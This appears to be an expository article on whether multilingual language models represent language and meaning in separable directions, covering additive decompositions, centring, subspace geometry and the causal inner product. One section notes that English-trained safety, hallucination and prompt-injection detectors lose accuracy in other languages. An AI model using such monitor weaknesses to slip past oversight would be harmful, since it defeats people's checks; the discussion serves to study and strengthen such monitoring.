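# How multilingual language models separate language from meaning

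## What it means to separate language from meaning in a model

A multilingual language model is a neural network that predicts text in many languages with a single set of parameters. It must represent both what a passage means and which language it is in. "The dog is asleep" and "Le chien dort", for example, have the same meaning in different languages. Some researchers who study the internals of these models have proposed that meaning and language are separable parts of the representation. The model represents every piece of text as a list of numbers. In the strongest version of the proposal, adding the same list of numbers to the list for any English text gives the list for its French translation.

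The proposal is a special case of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their internal numbers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace part of the hypothesis's appeal to word vectors from 2013, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". If a direction can represent the difference between male and female, one might also represent the difference between English and French.

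### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. Hidden states have several hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each hidden state is a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

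Each layer computes something from the current hidden states and adds the result to them, so the hidden state at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains how this lets a model store different information in different subspaces. (A subspace is a flat slice through the origin of the whole space, as a tabletop is a flat slice of a room.) Parts of a layer called attention heads move information between positions, so the hidden state at "bank" can come to reflect a "river" three words earlier. Each head works with a small share of the dimensions, often 64 or 128, and different heads can write to subspaces that do not overlap. Whatever a layer writes to a subspace stays there until another layer removes it. A model can therefore keep language and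 meaning in separate subspaces, though the design does not guarantee that training will produce this separation.

The last step, the unembedding, turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model has one unembedding vector per token, and the score is the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state: multiply the two lists number by number and add up. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the final hidden state of a context x and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of a token y. The probability that y comes next is then

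P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

Adding a vector v to λ(x) changes the score of y by v · γ(y), which does not depend on x. A v that points towards the unembedding vectors of French words and away from those of English words would therefore favour French by the same margin in every context. This is probably the clearest reason to expect a language to behave like a direction, but it applies only to the final layer. If v is added earlier, it passes through the remaining layers, which are not linear, so the margin is no longer guaranteed to be the same in every context. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory concerns the final layer, while experiments on many kinds of feature find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

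Most tests of the proposal use one of two types of model. One type, the masked language model, is given a text with some tokens hidden and learns to predict them from the words on both sides. A standard example is XLM-R, which was trained on 100 languages and introduced in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). It has a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and comes in two sizes, one with 12 layers and 768 dimensions and one with 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. Researchers are still developing models of this type. *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) presents one that covers over 1,800 languages.

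A generative model, such as Meta's Llama, writes text one token at a time, and its hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. This makes "the language of a hidden state" ambiguous. At the end of a request to translate a German word into Italian, the word just read and the next word are in different languages, and the hidden state may encode both languages.

### The additive model

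To make the proposal precise, take a set of concepts (dog, cat, water) and a set of languages, and run the model on the word for each concept in each language. Write e(c,l) for the hidden state of concept c in language l at some chosen layer. The additive model splits it into four parts:

e(c,l) = m + k(c) + v(l) + r(c,l)

Here m is the mean of all the hidden states. The concept component k(c) is the same in every language, and the language vector v(l) is the same for every concept. The remainder r(c,l) is what is left after subtracting these three terms from the hidden state. The concept components must sum to zero over all concepts, and the language vectors over all languages. Without these constraints the split would be arbitrary, since one could add any vector to every concept component and subtract it from m without changing the total.

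The parts can be estimated from averages alone. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, estimates them for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages, using the encoder (the half that processes the source text) of Meta's translation model NLLB-200. The concept component is the average for that concept over all languages, minus m. The language vector is the language mean (the average over all concepts in that language) minus m. These are the least-squares estimates, and they divide the total variation exactly among concepts, languages and a remainder. The remainder is about 30 per cent of the total in Mathewson's data.

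The language shift from English to French is the French mean minus the English mean, which equals v(fr) − v(en). Adding it to an English hidden state gives

e(c,en) + v(fr) − v(en) = e(c,fr) + r(c,en) − r(c,fr).

So the shift lands exactly on the French hidden state when the two remainders are equal, and otherwise misses by the difference between them.

The dispute is about that difference. The part of the remainder that depends on the particular pairing of concept and language is an interaction, and no fixed shift can produce it. Some interactions reflect real differences between languages. In Mathewson's data, words like "we" and "this" agree poorly across languages, and languages differ on whether "we" includes the listener. Other mismatches come from flaws in the word list. English "bark" means both the skin of a tree and the noise a dog makes, and a translation usually has to pick one.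 Distinguishing interactions from this kind of noise requires several contexts or wordings for each pair of concept and language, because a single vector per pair cannot separate the two.

### Two words in three dimensions

A toy example with three-number hidden states shows all of this at a size one can check by hand.

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −1) |
| cat | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, −1) |

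The overall mean is (1, 1, 0). The concept component is (1, −1, 0) for dog and (−1, 1, 0) for cat, and the language vector is (0, 0, 1) for English and (0, 0, −1) for French. Both pairs sum to zero, as they should, and every remainder is zero. The English mean is (1, 1, 1) and the French mean is (1, 1, −1), so the language shift from English to French is (0, 0, −2). Adding this shift to English dog, (2, 0, 1), gives French dog, (2, 0, −1), and adding it to English cat gives French cat.

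If French cat moves to (0, 2.6, −1.4) and the other three words stay where they are, the French mean becomes (1, 1.3, −1.2) and the language shift becomes (0, 0.3, −2.2). Adding this shift to English dog gives (2, 0.3, −1.2), which misses French dog by (0, 0.3, −0.2), even though neither "dog" has moved. This happens because the language shift is the average of the shifts the two words need, which are (0, 0, −2) for dog and (0, 0.6, −2.4) for cat. It therefore misses French cat by the same amount in the opposite direction. The remainder is (0, 0.15, −0.1) for English dog and the negative of that for French dog, so they differ by (0, 0.3, −0.2), which equals the miss for dog.

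Centring, which subtracts each language's mean from its hidden states, does not correct this. It removes m and v(l) but leaves the concept component and the remainder, which includes the interaction. In the first grid, English dog and French dog are both at (1, −1, 0) after centring. In the second, English dog is at the same point, but French dog is at (1, −1.3, 0.2).

### Four claims that often run together

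When people say that a model separates language from meaning, they may have any of these in mind:

1. A simple classifier can read the language off the hidden state.
2. Language and concept lie in different subspaces, and in the strict form these are orthogonal, i.e. at right angles to each other.
3. One fixed shift changes the language for every concept.
4. The model itself uses the two parts separately when it produces its output.

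Park and colleagues draw similar distinctions, using English and French as an example. "Linear" can mean that the differences within translation pairs all point the same way, that a linear formula recovers the probability of French output, or that adding a vector switches the output to French and changes nothing else. They prove connections between these senses, but only for the final layer and under stated conditions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family", and evidence for one member is not automatically evidence for another.

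In the altered grid, the third coordinate is 1 for both English words, −1 for French dog and −1.4 for French cat, so a classifier can always identify the language from the sign of that coordinate. But no single vector turns both English words into their French counterparts, because the coordinate must change by −2 for dog and −2.4 for cat. A fixed shift works only if the English and French hidden states are arranged in the same shape, while a classifier needs only a boundary between them.

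A single shift can also turn English words into their French counterparts even when no flat cut separates the two languages. Suppose English cat is at (0, 2, 0), French cat at (1, 1, 0), English dog at (2, 0, 0) and French dog at (3, −1, 0). The shift (1, −1, 0) is exact for both words, but the four points lie on one line in the order English, French, English, French, so no single cut separates the languages. This matters little for real hidden states because they have so many dimensions, but it shows that a working shift need not give language a subspace of its own.

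A right angle between language and concept directions should be interpreted with some caution. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) write the strict form of separation as a concept vector in one subspace plus a language vector in its orthogonal complement. They then test whether language and concept can vary independently by swapping hidden states between translation prompts. Such a split is sufficient for independence but not necessary. If each French word sat at its English counterpart plus (1, −1, −2), the shift would lean towards the dog end of the concept direction and would still work perfectly for both words. Near-orthogonality is also common by chance. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.03, where 0 is a right angle, and Lee and colleagues note that this weakened earlier claims about orthogonal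 concept directions. Park and colleagues also explain that applying an invertible linear transformation to the unembedding vectors and a compensating one to the final hidden states can change the angles while leaving every output probability the same, so training does not determine which angles are the right ones.

Earlier results with single words give reason to look closely at the test set when evaluating fixed shifts. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75 per cent of analogies of the king-and-queen type on the usual tests but under 30 per cent on a larger and more varied one.

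The claim about use is the hardest to establish. Suppose that in the first grid every later layer depended only on the first two coordinates. Language would then be readable, orthogonal to concept and exactly shiftable, but adding the shift would not change the output. A probe, which is a classifier fitted to hidden states, can show that information is present, but showing that the model uses it requires changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes to match.

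Evidence for the separation can also come from the model's own components. *Translation Heads* (2026) extracts vectors from two kinds of attention head, one for language and one for equivalence of meaning, as models in Google's open Gemma 3 family translate. In the one-billion-parameter version, the unembedding turns the language head's English–French vector into French words such as "que" and "tout". It turns the meaning head's vector into a mixture that includes Russian, Arabic, Thai and Chinese tokens. If different heads handle language and meaning, the separation would be part of how the model works and not just a product of an analyst's averages. However, decoding a vector into words is still an interpretation, so causal evidence has to come from interventions.

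### What carries over from one language to another

Developers often build filters, monitors and steering methods (which add vectors to hidden states to change a model's behaviour) in one language and then rely on them in others. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to care about separability in *When Language Representations Interact*. They conclude from three models that languages are "largely separable but not independent".

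The additive model suggests how a monitor could fail when the language changes. A linear detector computes a score w · e from a hidden state e and raises a flag above some threshold. Going from English to French changes the score by w · (v(fr) − v(en)), plus any contribution from the interaction. When there is no interaction, the detector works unchanged if w is orthogonal to the language shift. If w is not orthogonal to it, every French score moves by the same amount, so the cases keep their ranking but the threshold is wrong. In the first toy grid, a dog detector that computes the first coordinate minus the second plus three times the third gives 5 for English dog and 1 for English cat, and a threshold of 3 separates them. The French scores are −1 and −5, so the detector labels both French cases as cats, even though dog still scores higher than cat. English examples alone could not have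 exposed this flaw, because the third coordinate never varies in English.

Something like this may happen in practice. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) trained detectors on English data to identify models' false answers, and their accuracy dropped sharply in other languages. The paper suggests, more from intuition than measurement, that true and false answers stay well separated in a language like Urdu but fall on the wrong side of the threshold learned from English. Training detectors on several languages together brought their performance close to that of detectors trained and tested in the same language.

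Other studies report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Adding a constant to every score in a language cannot lower the AUROC for that language, so a drop must have another cause, perhaps an interaction between language and meaning or the model's weaker grasp of the language. The drop is sometimes small. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained a probe on English data from Qwen3-8B to detect when an agent had been exposed to malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. The probe's AUROC was 0.975 on English and 0.940 on a Chinese version of the same tasks, and some of that gap arose because some runs went differently in Chinese. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained harmfulness probes only on English in two models. The probes transferred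 less well to languages with less training data once the test included harmless prompts that are hard to tell from harmful ones.

Interventions on meaning can also affect language. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) compared the directions associated with harmful or harmless responses with those associated with language identity. The two sets overlap in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, especially in the late layers where the safety signal is strongest, but are largely separate in Gemma 2 9B. Where they overlap, intervening on safety features can also degrade the language of the reply, and in one case it switched the output language completely.

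*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) gave models worked examples in one language and a task in another. How close the two languages lie inside the model predicted success much better than their linguistic similarity did. But pushing languages closer together may not improve transfer. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) tried this with encoder models, the family that includes XLM-R, and the closer alignment did not directly translate into better classification in other languages. Closeness may be partly a by-product of whatever makes transfer work, such as plentiful training text in both languages.

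## Where words and sentences of different languages lie in the hidden states

If a single language shift works for every text, adding the English–German shift to the hidden state of an English sentence should bring it close to that of its German translation. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) tested this on multilingual BERT (mBERT), a masked language model from Google with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Its input had no language marker, and nothing in its training explicitly rewarded similar hidden states for translations.

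Pires and colleagues took 5,000 English–German sentence pairs and averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens to get one vector per sentence at each layer. They subtracted the English vector from the German one in every pair and averaged the differences. They then added this average difference to each English vector and looked for the nearest German vector. In all but the lowest layers, the nearest vector belonged to the correct translation more than half the time, whereas a random guess would be right 0.02 per cent of the time. English–Russian and Hindi–Urdu gave similar results. Accuracy dropped in the last few layers, perhaps because predicting the missing words requires more language-specific information there.

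This test shows only that the shift is roughly right, which is less than the additive model predicts. A shifted vector can land far from its target and still pass, as long as no other German sentence is closer.

### Subtracting each language's mean

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, centred the hidden states instead. For straight-line distances the two procedures are equivalent. If a is an English vector, b a German one, and μ(en) and μ(de) are the language means, then

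(a − μ(en)) − (b − μ(de)) = (a + μ(de) − μ(en)) − b.

Centring has the practical advantage of needing no translations, because any text in a language can be used to estimate that language's mean. Libovický and colleagues used about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per language. They argue that centring works because function words and common constructions appear in nearly every sentence of a language and so remain in the average, while the content that differs between sentences mostly cancels out.

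Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, extended the tests to XLM-R and several variants of mBERT. For 3,000 sentences in each of six languages, they tried to find the translation among 3,000 candidates in another language by picking the one with the highest cosine similarity. They did this with the original vectors, with centred vectors, and with vectors mapped linearly onto the English ones, using a map fitted on 500 to 3,000 translation pairs per language. They also trained a linear classifier to identify which of 73 languages a sentence was in. The table gives the percentages correct. UDify is a version of mBERT trained further on grammatical parsing.

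| | Matching, original | Matching, centred | Matching, linear map | Language named, original | Language named, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 77.6 | 83.8 | 98.3 | 96.0 | 85.3 |
| XLM-R | 88.3 | 92.3 | 99.6 | 95.0 | 84.6 |
| UDify | 31.4 | 56.4 | 90.6 | 95.9 | 85.4 |

Centring removed 28 per cent of mBERT's matching errors and 34 per cent of XLM-R's. The linear map removed nearly all the rest. A linear map can rotate and stretch vectors as well as shift them. If the English counterpart of a French vector x is Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b a fixed vector, then the shift that x needs is (A − I)x + b, where I is the identity matrix. Unless A equals I, this shift depends on the sentence, so the additive model counts it as an interaction, even though the same linear map applies to every sentence. The rise in matching accuracy from 83.8 per cent with centring to 98.3 per cent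 with the linear map therefore suggests that a good part of what a fixed shift misses is linear. Some of the gain may arise because a regression also damps any direction in which one language does not predict the other.

Centring removes the overall mean m as well as the language vectors, and both changes can affect a test that uses cosines. Before centring, hidden states share a large common component that raises the cosine between any two of them. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that even pairs of unrelated questions had an average cosine above 0.90 in several Qwen models. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore come from removing this common component rather than the language vectors.

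The last column is surprising. If every language has exactly the same mean, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average cross-entropy loss than one that ignores its input, so accuracy should fall to about chance. It did fall to chance, from 99.5 to 2.3 per cent, when Libovický and colleagues centred an older kind of word vector in 44 languages. For mBERT, the 2019 paper reported a fall from 91.9 to 28.5 per cent, which the 2020 paper replaced with the much smaller fall in the table. The subtracted means probably did not quite match the means of the sentences given to the classifier. Even after perfect centring, a nonlinear classifier could use other differences between languages, such as how widely their hidden states spread. Centring cannot help identify the language of a text, because one has to know the language to choose which mean to subtract.

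Finding a translation among 3,000 unrelated sentences also requires only a rough idea of the meaning. Libovický and colleagues ran a finer test on English–German machine translations, measuring how well the cosine between a source sentence and its translation correlates with how much editing the translation needs. For mBERT the correlation was 0.005 after centring and 0.163 with the linear map. A small network trained on the same vectors to predict the amount of editing reached 0.419, but it seems to have relied mostly on the difficulty of the sentence, since it did almost as well when it saw only the source.

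Subtracting a language vector still helps with some recent models. In *SHIFT*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to search over documents in several languages at once. This is harder than choosing among candidates in one language, because the language vector raises the ranking of documents in the query's language. In one example, 10 of the top 14 results for an English query were irrelevant English documents, although the collection held a correct document in each of 14 languages. Jang and colleagues computed the average difference between translations and their English originals, and subtracted a fraction of it from every non-English document vector. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, this raised the search model multilingual-e5-large from 0.633 to 0.737, but bge-m3 only from 0.715 to 0.717. A constant offset between languages therefore explains very few of bge-m3's remaining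 errors.

### The shape of 88 languages in XLM-R

Matching tests compare individual translations, but Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) compared whole languages in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*. They used the smaller version of XLM-R and about 262,000 tokens of web text for each of almost all 88 languages. At each layer, they computed each language's mean hidden state and the directions in which its hidden states vary most, keeping enough directions to account for a fixed share of the variance. Together, the mean and these directions define an affine subspace, a flat slice that passes through the language mean instead of the origin. The median subspace had 335 of the 768 dimensions.

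To see whether a slice contains what the model needs, they projected hidden states onto it:

P(x) = μ + VVᵀ(x − μ),

where μ is the language mean and the columns of V are the directions kept. The projection keeps the part of x − μ that lies along those directions and deletes the rest. Chang and colleagues made this replacement at one layer, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measured perplexity, which is the inverse of the (geometric) average probability the model gives to the correct tokens. Lower is better.

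Projecting a language's hidden states onto that language's own subspace raised perplexity only a little, even though this removed more than half the dimensions. Projecting them onto another language's subspace raised perplexity a lot. But shifting the other language's subspace to pass through the first language's mean made the increase in the middle layers only moderately larger than with the first language's own subspace. Most of the harm therefore came from the wrong mean rather than the wrong directions.

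The same thing happens in the first toy grid from the introduction, where each language varies only along the line from dog to cat. The English and French slices are therefore parallel lines at heights 1 and −1. Projecting English dog, (2, 0, 1), onto the French line gives (2, 0, −1), which is French dog. If we first shift the French line up so that it passes through the English mean, the projection leaves English dog where it was.

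Chang and colleagues also compared the slices directly, without running the model. They described each language by its covariance matrix K, which records how its hidden states spread around their mean, and used the distance

d(A,B) = √Σ(log λᵢ)²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K(A)⁻¹K(B). These are the ratios between the two languages' variances along suitably chosen axes, so the distance is zero if the spreads are identical. Since a raw number of this kind means little, they worked out how far one would have to rotate a language's own spread to get the same distance. In layers 6 to 11 the average distance between two languages was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees. Spanish and Chinese in layer 8 were two degrees apart.

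The distances that correspond to a rotation of five degrees also correspond to stretching or shrinking every axis by up to 1.6 times, which changes the variance along each axis by a factor of up to about 2.6. Even a small rotation can produce a large distance when the hidden states spread much further in some directions than in others. "Similar" therefore seems a fair description, but "nearly identical" would be too strong.

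A larger gap between this result and the additive model is that Chang and colleagues did not use translated text, and neither a mean nor a covariance shows which point stands for which concept. If French dog and French cat swap positions in the toy grid, the French mean and covariance don't change, so the language shift doesn't either, but it now takes English dog to French cat. Languages can therefore have the same shape without having their concepts in the same places. Ruling this out requires tests with translations, like those of Pires and Libovický.

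Chang and colleagues searched for language-neutral axes that encode a token's position in the text, using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. Hidden states from all languages formed the same patterns along these axes, including curves, spirals and a nearly perfect torus. A circular pattern can encode position relative to nearby tokens, and a curve can encode absolute position. The shared patterns are not very surprising, because XLM-R receives position in the same form for every language and only has to preserve it.

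Part of speech is a better test, since the model isn't given part-of-speech labels. The axes that separate nouns, verbs and adjectives also grouped hidden states by part of speech and not by language, and the axes from layer 8 did so in layers 1 to 10. The evidence is a set of plots, with no measure of how language-neutral the axes are. The axes for different features were often orthogonal, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be chance in a space with so many dimensions.

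Another of their experiments changed the language of the model's predictions. For each language, they listed the tokens that occur at least once per million in its web text, leaving out 945 tokens, mostly numbers and punctuation, that nearly all the languages share. In the unmodified model, 75 per cent of predicted tokens were on the list for the language of the text, and 10 per cent were on the list for another chosen language, because the lists overlap. Adding the language shift at a single layer substantially raised the share on the chosen language's list, as did projecting onto that language's slice. When both were applied, 47 per cent of predicted tokens were on the chosen language's list and 21 per cent were on the original language's, averaged over layers.

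Projection helps because hidden states vary a lot along some directions in one language and hardly at all in the other. A shift moves the average along such a direction but keeps the spread, which may act as noise in later layers. Projection removes the spread by setting every hidden state to the target language's mean in that direction. The additive model fails here on a small scale because it assumes that the languages differ only by constants.

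The experiment checks which language the tokens belong to, but not whether they are correct translations. It is good evidence that the means encode language in a form XLM-R uses, but it doesn't show whether the meaning survives the change. Chang and colleagues point out that the sample of languages may also make the result look stronger than it is, because 52 of the 88 are Indo-European, two are African and none is Native American.

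### Concept, language and the remainder in NLLB-200

Mathewson measures how much of the variance in the hidden states comes from the concept and how much from the language, using the 101 concepts and 135 languages of the NLLB-200 study. The encoder reads each word once alone and once inside the English sentence "I saw a … near the river". For the sentence, Mathewson averages only the hidden states of the word itself. The table gives each part's percentage of the total variance.

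| | Word alone | Word in an English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 44.7 | 64.4 |
| Language | 25.7 | 3.8 |
| Remainder | 29.6 | 31.8 |

Placing a word in an English sentence cuts the share of language to about a seventh of what it is for the word alone, because attention mixes the same English words into every hidden state. The 3.8 per cent therefore applies to foreign words in English sentences, and the share could be quite different for a French word in a French sentence. A word alone, however, has no context to show which sense is meant. In both settings the encoder also receives a tag naming the word's language, so some of the language vector may come from the tag.

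The remainder, still an unknown mixture of interaction and noise, stays at about 30 per cent in both. It contains almost all the noise. If the data were pure noise, 98 per cent of the variance would fall in the remainder, because it has nearly all the degrees of freedom in a table of this size.

These shares also give a rough estimate of how well a fixed shift would work. For words alone, the average squared distance between translations is proportional to 25.7 + 29.6, and a language shift removes the 25.7, or 46 per cent of the total. Inside the English sentence, it removes only 11 per cent because the language share is small there. But a shifted word can still be closest to its translation. For words alone, the average squared distance after the shift, in the same units, is 29.6 to a word's own translation and 44.7 + 29.6 = 74.3 to a word for a different concept. This is probably why matching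 tests succeed so often even though the additive model leaves so much unexplained.

Some of the remainder appears systematic. Mathewson took 15 related pairs of concepts, such as man and woman, and tested whether their remainders point in the same direction within a language. The average cosine was 0.17 in the English sentence and 0.23 for words alone, while seven unrelated pairs averaged about zero. The cosine was 0.35 for man and woman, and 0.34 for "I" and "we". Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. Pure noise would not produce this pattern, but something shallow could, such as related words sharing a stem in some languages. Cosines of this size also mean that most of the remainder is not shared even between related words.

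Mathewson's centring results help answer the question that the cosine tests on mBERT left open. The measure is the average distance between different concepts divided by the average distance between translations of the same concept, and it is 1.01 when the concept labels are shuffled. For words alone the ratio was 1.15, so "dog" in one language was barely closer to "dog" in another than unrelated concepts were to each other. Subtracting only the overall mean raised the ratio to 1.76, and subtracting each language's own mean raised it to 2.46. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from removing an average that is not specific to any language. Shared spelling does not explain the rest, because the ratio after centring was higher, 2.60, between languages with different scripts. For words in the English sentence, centring raised the ratio from 2.25 to 2.69.

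Translations agree much better for some concepts than for others. Mathewson measured agreement by the average cosine between a concept's hidden states in different languages, after removing the overall mean and the three directions with the most variance. Words for people averaged 0.77 and words for natural phenomena 0.72, against 0.54 for verbs and 0.45 for pronouns and pointing words such as "this". The highest score was 0.91 for "night" and the lowest was 0.12 for "louse", which is rare in web text. "Lie" and "fly", which like "bark" are ambiguous in English, also scored low.

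The alignment builds up gradually. Between the seventh and eleventh of the encoder's 12 layers, the distance between different concepts hardly changed, while translations of the same concept moved 43 per cent closer together. In the last layer, translations moved apart again, mainly for pronouns and verbs, while words such as "rain", "tree" and "dog" stayed together. Pires and colleagues also saw a late decline in alignment in mBERT, though its last layer feeds a prediction of missing words, whereas the last layer of NLLB-200's encoder feeds the half of the model that produces the translation.

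All these results come from a single 600-million-parameter model built only for translation. Unlike the training of a general language model, its training directly rewards putting translations in the same place.

### Does language disappear in the middle layers?

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that language rather than content dominates every layer. They took 400,000 sentences from the Europarl corpus of European Parliament proceedings, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and ran them through Llama 3.2 1B, a small generative model with 16 layers. They averaged the hidden states of each sentence, standardised the results, and measured the cosine distance from every sentence to the mean of each language. At layers 1, 8 and 16, between 98 and 99 per cent of sentences were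 nearest to the mean of their own language. The lowest figure for any language in any layer was 96.5 per cent, or 92 per cent when they used transcripts of TED talks.

The additive model predicts this result. Suppose that it holds exactly and that the language vectors are orthogonal to the concept components. The squared distance from a sentence to the mean of its own language l is then |k(c)|², and to the mean of another language l′ it is

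|k(c)|² + |v(l) − v(l′)|².

The second is larger whenever the two language vectors differ, so every sentence is nearest to its own language's mean, however small the language vectors are. The same holds for cosines after subtracting the overall mean.

If the third coordinate in the first toy grid is shrunk from ±1 to ±0.01, English dog is 0.02 away from French dog and 2.83 away from English cat. Concept then accounts for practically all the variation, but all four words are still nearest to the mean of their own language. Content averages out of a language mean, so distances to language means don't show whether content or language accounts for more of the variation. Finding that out requires comparing the distance between a sentence and its translation with the distance between that sentence and others in the same language, or splitting the variance as Mathewson does.

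Averaging over tokens and standardising, two steps in the method, probably also make language look stronger. Averaging weakens content more than language, because content varies from token to token within a sentence while the language stays the same. Standardising usually gives each dimension the same variance, which increases the weight of dimensions where the hidden states vary little. That may matter here because *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found language identity in directions that the metrics most sensitive to high variance discard or underweight.

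Martins and Dunn do show that the middle layers retain information about a sentence's language. They also trained a language classifier on sentences in 200 languages and tested it at every layer. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. A middle layer can evidently represent meaning in the same way for every language and still encode which language the sentence is in. Martins and Dunn write that their results do not rule out language-agnostic conceptual information in these layers.

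A smaller experiment in the same paper used 70 sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("this document will be published this week"). Martins and Dunn put a sentence that was clearly Spanish, Portuguese or French before each one and measured the hidden states of only the ambiguous sentence. The French sentences had the largest effect. They shifted the hidden states towards the French mean, though much less in the first and last layers than in the layers between. The language component of a hidden state therefore depends partly on the surrounding text, not only on the token.

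### Position and use

The matching results in the table suggest that how easily a classifier can identify the language from a model's hidden states is a poor predictor of how well the model does on a given task. The classifier identified the language with 96 per cent accuracy for both mBERT and UDify, but matching accuracy was 78 per cent for one and 31 per cent for the other.

*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) tested this more directly on models that match captions with images. A classifier could identify which of 13 languages a caption was in from MetaCLIP-2's representations with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Erasing all the language information that a linear classifier could use reduced this accuracy to chance, but changed accuracy in matching captions to images by at most 1.5 percentage points. Erasing the same number of random directions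 had about the same effect on matching.

Averaging the vectors of one caption in six languages raised matching from 78.1 to 95.5 per cent. In the additive model, averaging cancels much of the language vectors and also shrinks the remainders, the parts of the hidden states that belong neither to the language nor to the shared concept. Since erasing language alone did so little, most of the gain presumably came from shrinking the remainders.

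Chang and colleagues also point out that when hidden states from two languages have the same distribution along an axis, the axis looks neutral, but later layers can still extract different features from it in each language. Plots and variance shares would not reveal this. Their perplexity and vocabulary experiments partly avoid the problem because they change the hidden states and then run the rest of the model on them.

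## How the directions for different languages relate to one another

Eight languages form 28 pairs, and each pair has its own language shift. In the additive model, all 28 shifts are differences between eight language vectors, so how the shifts relate to one another depends on how those vectors are arranged. Each language may have an independent direction, or Spanish and Portuguese may have nearly the same one. If they do, a vector that makes Spanish words more likely will also make Portuguese words more likely.

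Testing this requires measuring angles between directions, but training doesn't determine those angles. Park and colleagues propose measuring them in the unembedding with the causal inner product, which is chosen so that concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues started with pairs of words that differ only in language, such as "April" and "avril". For each pair, they subtracted the English word's unembedding vector from the French word's. The average of these differences gives the direction of the English–French contrast. They used 46 pairs for English–French in Llama 2 7B and 22 for German–Spanish.

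Two concepts are causally separable if either can change while the other stays the same. Language and sex are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot make both changes at once. An inner product, such as the dot product, is a rule that turns two vectors into a number and defines lengths and angles. A causal inner product gives zero for the vectors of any two causally separable concepts.

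To find one, Park and colleagues assume that if you draw a token at random from the vocabulary, its scores on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, tells you little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads them to

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. To see why, let a token with unembedding vector γ have the score aᵀΣ⁻¹γ on the concept with direction a. The covariance of the scores on two concepts is aᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹b, which simplifies to aᵀΣ⁻¹b. The scores are therefore uncorrelated exactly when the two directions are at right angles. The assumption allows other inner products too, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among them.

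A vocabulary of four words in two dimensions shows the effect.

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (−2, −1) | queen (0, 1) |
| French | roi (0, −1) | reine (2, 1) |

Going from English to French always adds (2, 0), and going from male to female always adds (2, 2). The ordinary cosine between these directions is 0.71, which makes the two concepts look related even though they vary freely. The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying (2, 2) by the inverse gives (0, 2), whose dot product with (2, 0) is zero, so the directions are orthogonal when the covariance is taken into account.

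Multiplying every unembedding vector by Σ^(−1/2) and then using the ordinary dot product gives the same angles. This multiplication, called whitening, makes the vocabulary spread equally in all directions. It made less difference in Llama 2, where most separable concepts were already close to orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. In Gemma 2B, the ordinary dot product failed to reflect meaning, but the causal inner product still worked.

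### Contrasts that share a language

Suppose that English, French and German have vectors e, f and g, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. These languages are as independent as they can be. Yet

(f − e) · (g − e) = f·g − f·e − e·g + e·e = 1,

and both differences have length √2, so the cosine between the English–French and English–German contrasts is 0.5. They overlap because both subtract English, which is no sign of entanglement. For two contrasts with no language in common, such as English–French and German–Spanish, the cosine is zero.

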